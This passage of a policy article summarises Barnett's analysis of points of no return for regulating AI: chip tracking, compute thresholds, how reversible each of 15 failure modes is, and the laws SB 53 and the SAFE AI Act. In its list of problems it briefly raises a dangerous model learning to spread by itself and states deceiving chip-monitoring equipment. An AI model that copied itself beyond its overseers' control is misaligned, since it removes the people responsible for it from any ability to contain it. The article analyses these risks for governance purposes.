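- **Hardware.** Chips could spread too widely to track, new factories could start making them, or states could learn to deceive the monitoring equipment.
- **Computing limits.** Developers could spread a training run across many small sites, or find methods that need far less computing. Attempts to restrict that research could fail.
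- **Dangerous models.** A developer could train a catastrophically dangerous model, release it or lose it to thieves, and a model could eventually learn to spread by itself.
- **Politics.** People could come to depend on AI, companies could gain more influence, governments could refuse inspections or fail to punish cheating, and conflict between the United States and China could prevent an agreement.

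The problems can make one another worse. For example, a more efficient training method becomes more dangerous if thousands of chips are missing, because whoever holds those chips can do more with them.

Training a dangerous model would be an especially serious turning point because regulators would then have to watch far more computers, many of them belonging to people who had never trained a model. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the finished model may take only a few. The model's files could fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a developer could delete them and still be unable to prove that no copy survived.

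Barnett also rates how easily governments could recover from each of the 15 problems. Five are almost impossible to reverse: more efficient methods, new approaches to AI, and the creation, release or independent spread of a dangerous model. Six are difficult to reverse. The other four, which include company influence, refusal to accept inspections and weak enforcement, are reversible.

The sceptics' argument rests mostly on reversible problems. Voters can replace a government that favours AI companies, and a new government can enforce rules that its predecessor ignored, but neither can undo the discovery of a better algorithm. If Barnett is right, political failure does not make regulation impossible today, but it could allow technical changes that later make strict regulation impossible.

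The argument that governments can still act depends largely on how concentrated AI hardware is. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a few factories produce nearly all advanced chips. Barnett recommends tracking existing chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, following what models can do, and talking to other governments. The EU's information requests and California's incident reports help governments follow what models can do, and export controls help keep chip production concentrated. But none of the laws in the first table requires developers to declare how many chips they own.

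Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and therefore recommends acting early. The same uncertainty means that nobody can be sure there is still time to act. The paper's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to build another dangerous one, and a laboratory might already have such a model without recognising it. Even so, this uncertainty doesn't justify confidently claiming that regulation is impossible.

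Some kinds of regulation would remain possible even if governments lost the ability to halt AI development. Barnett notes that chip monitoring matters less for rules based on liability or company reports. If more efficient methods made a limit on computing power useless, a government could still fine a company for lying about its tests or make it pay for damage.

Delay weakens any rule that relies on a fixed computing threshold, including SB 53. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. In that time, the computing needed would fall about fivefold on the lowest estimate and more than 400-fold on the highest.
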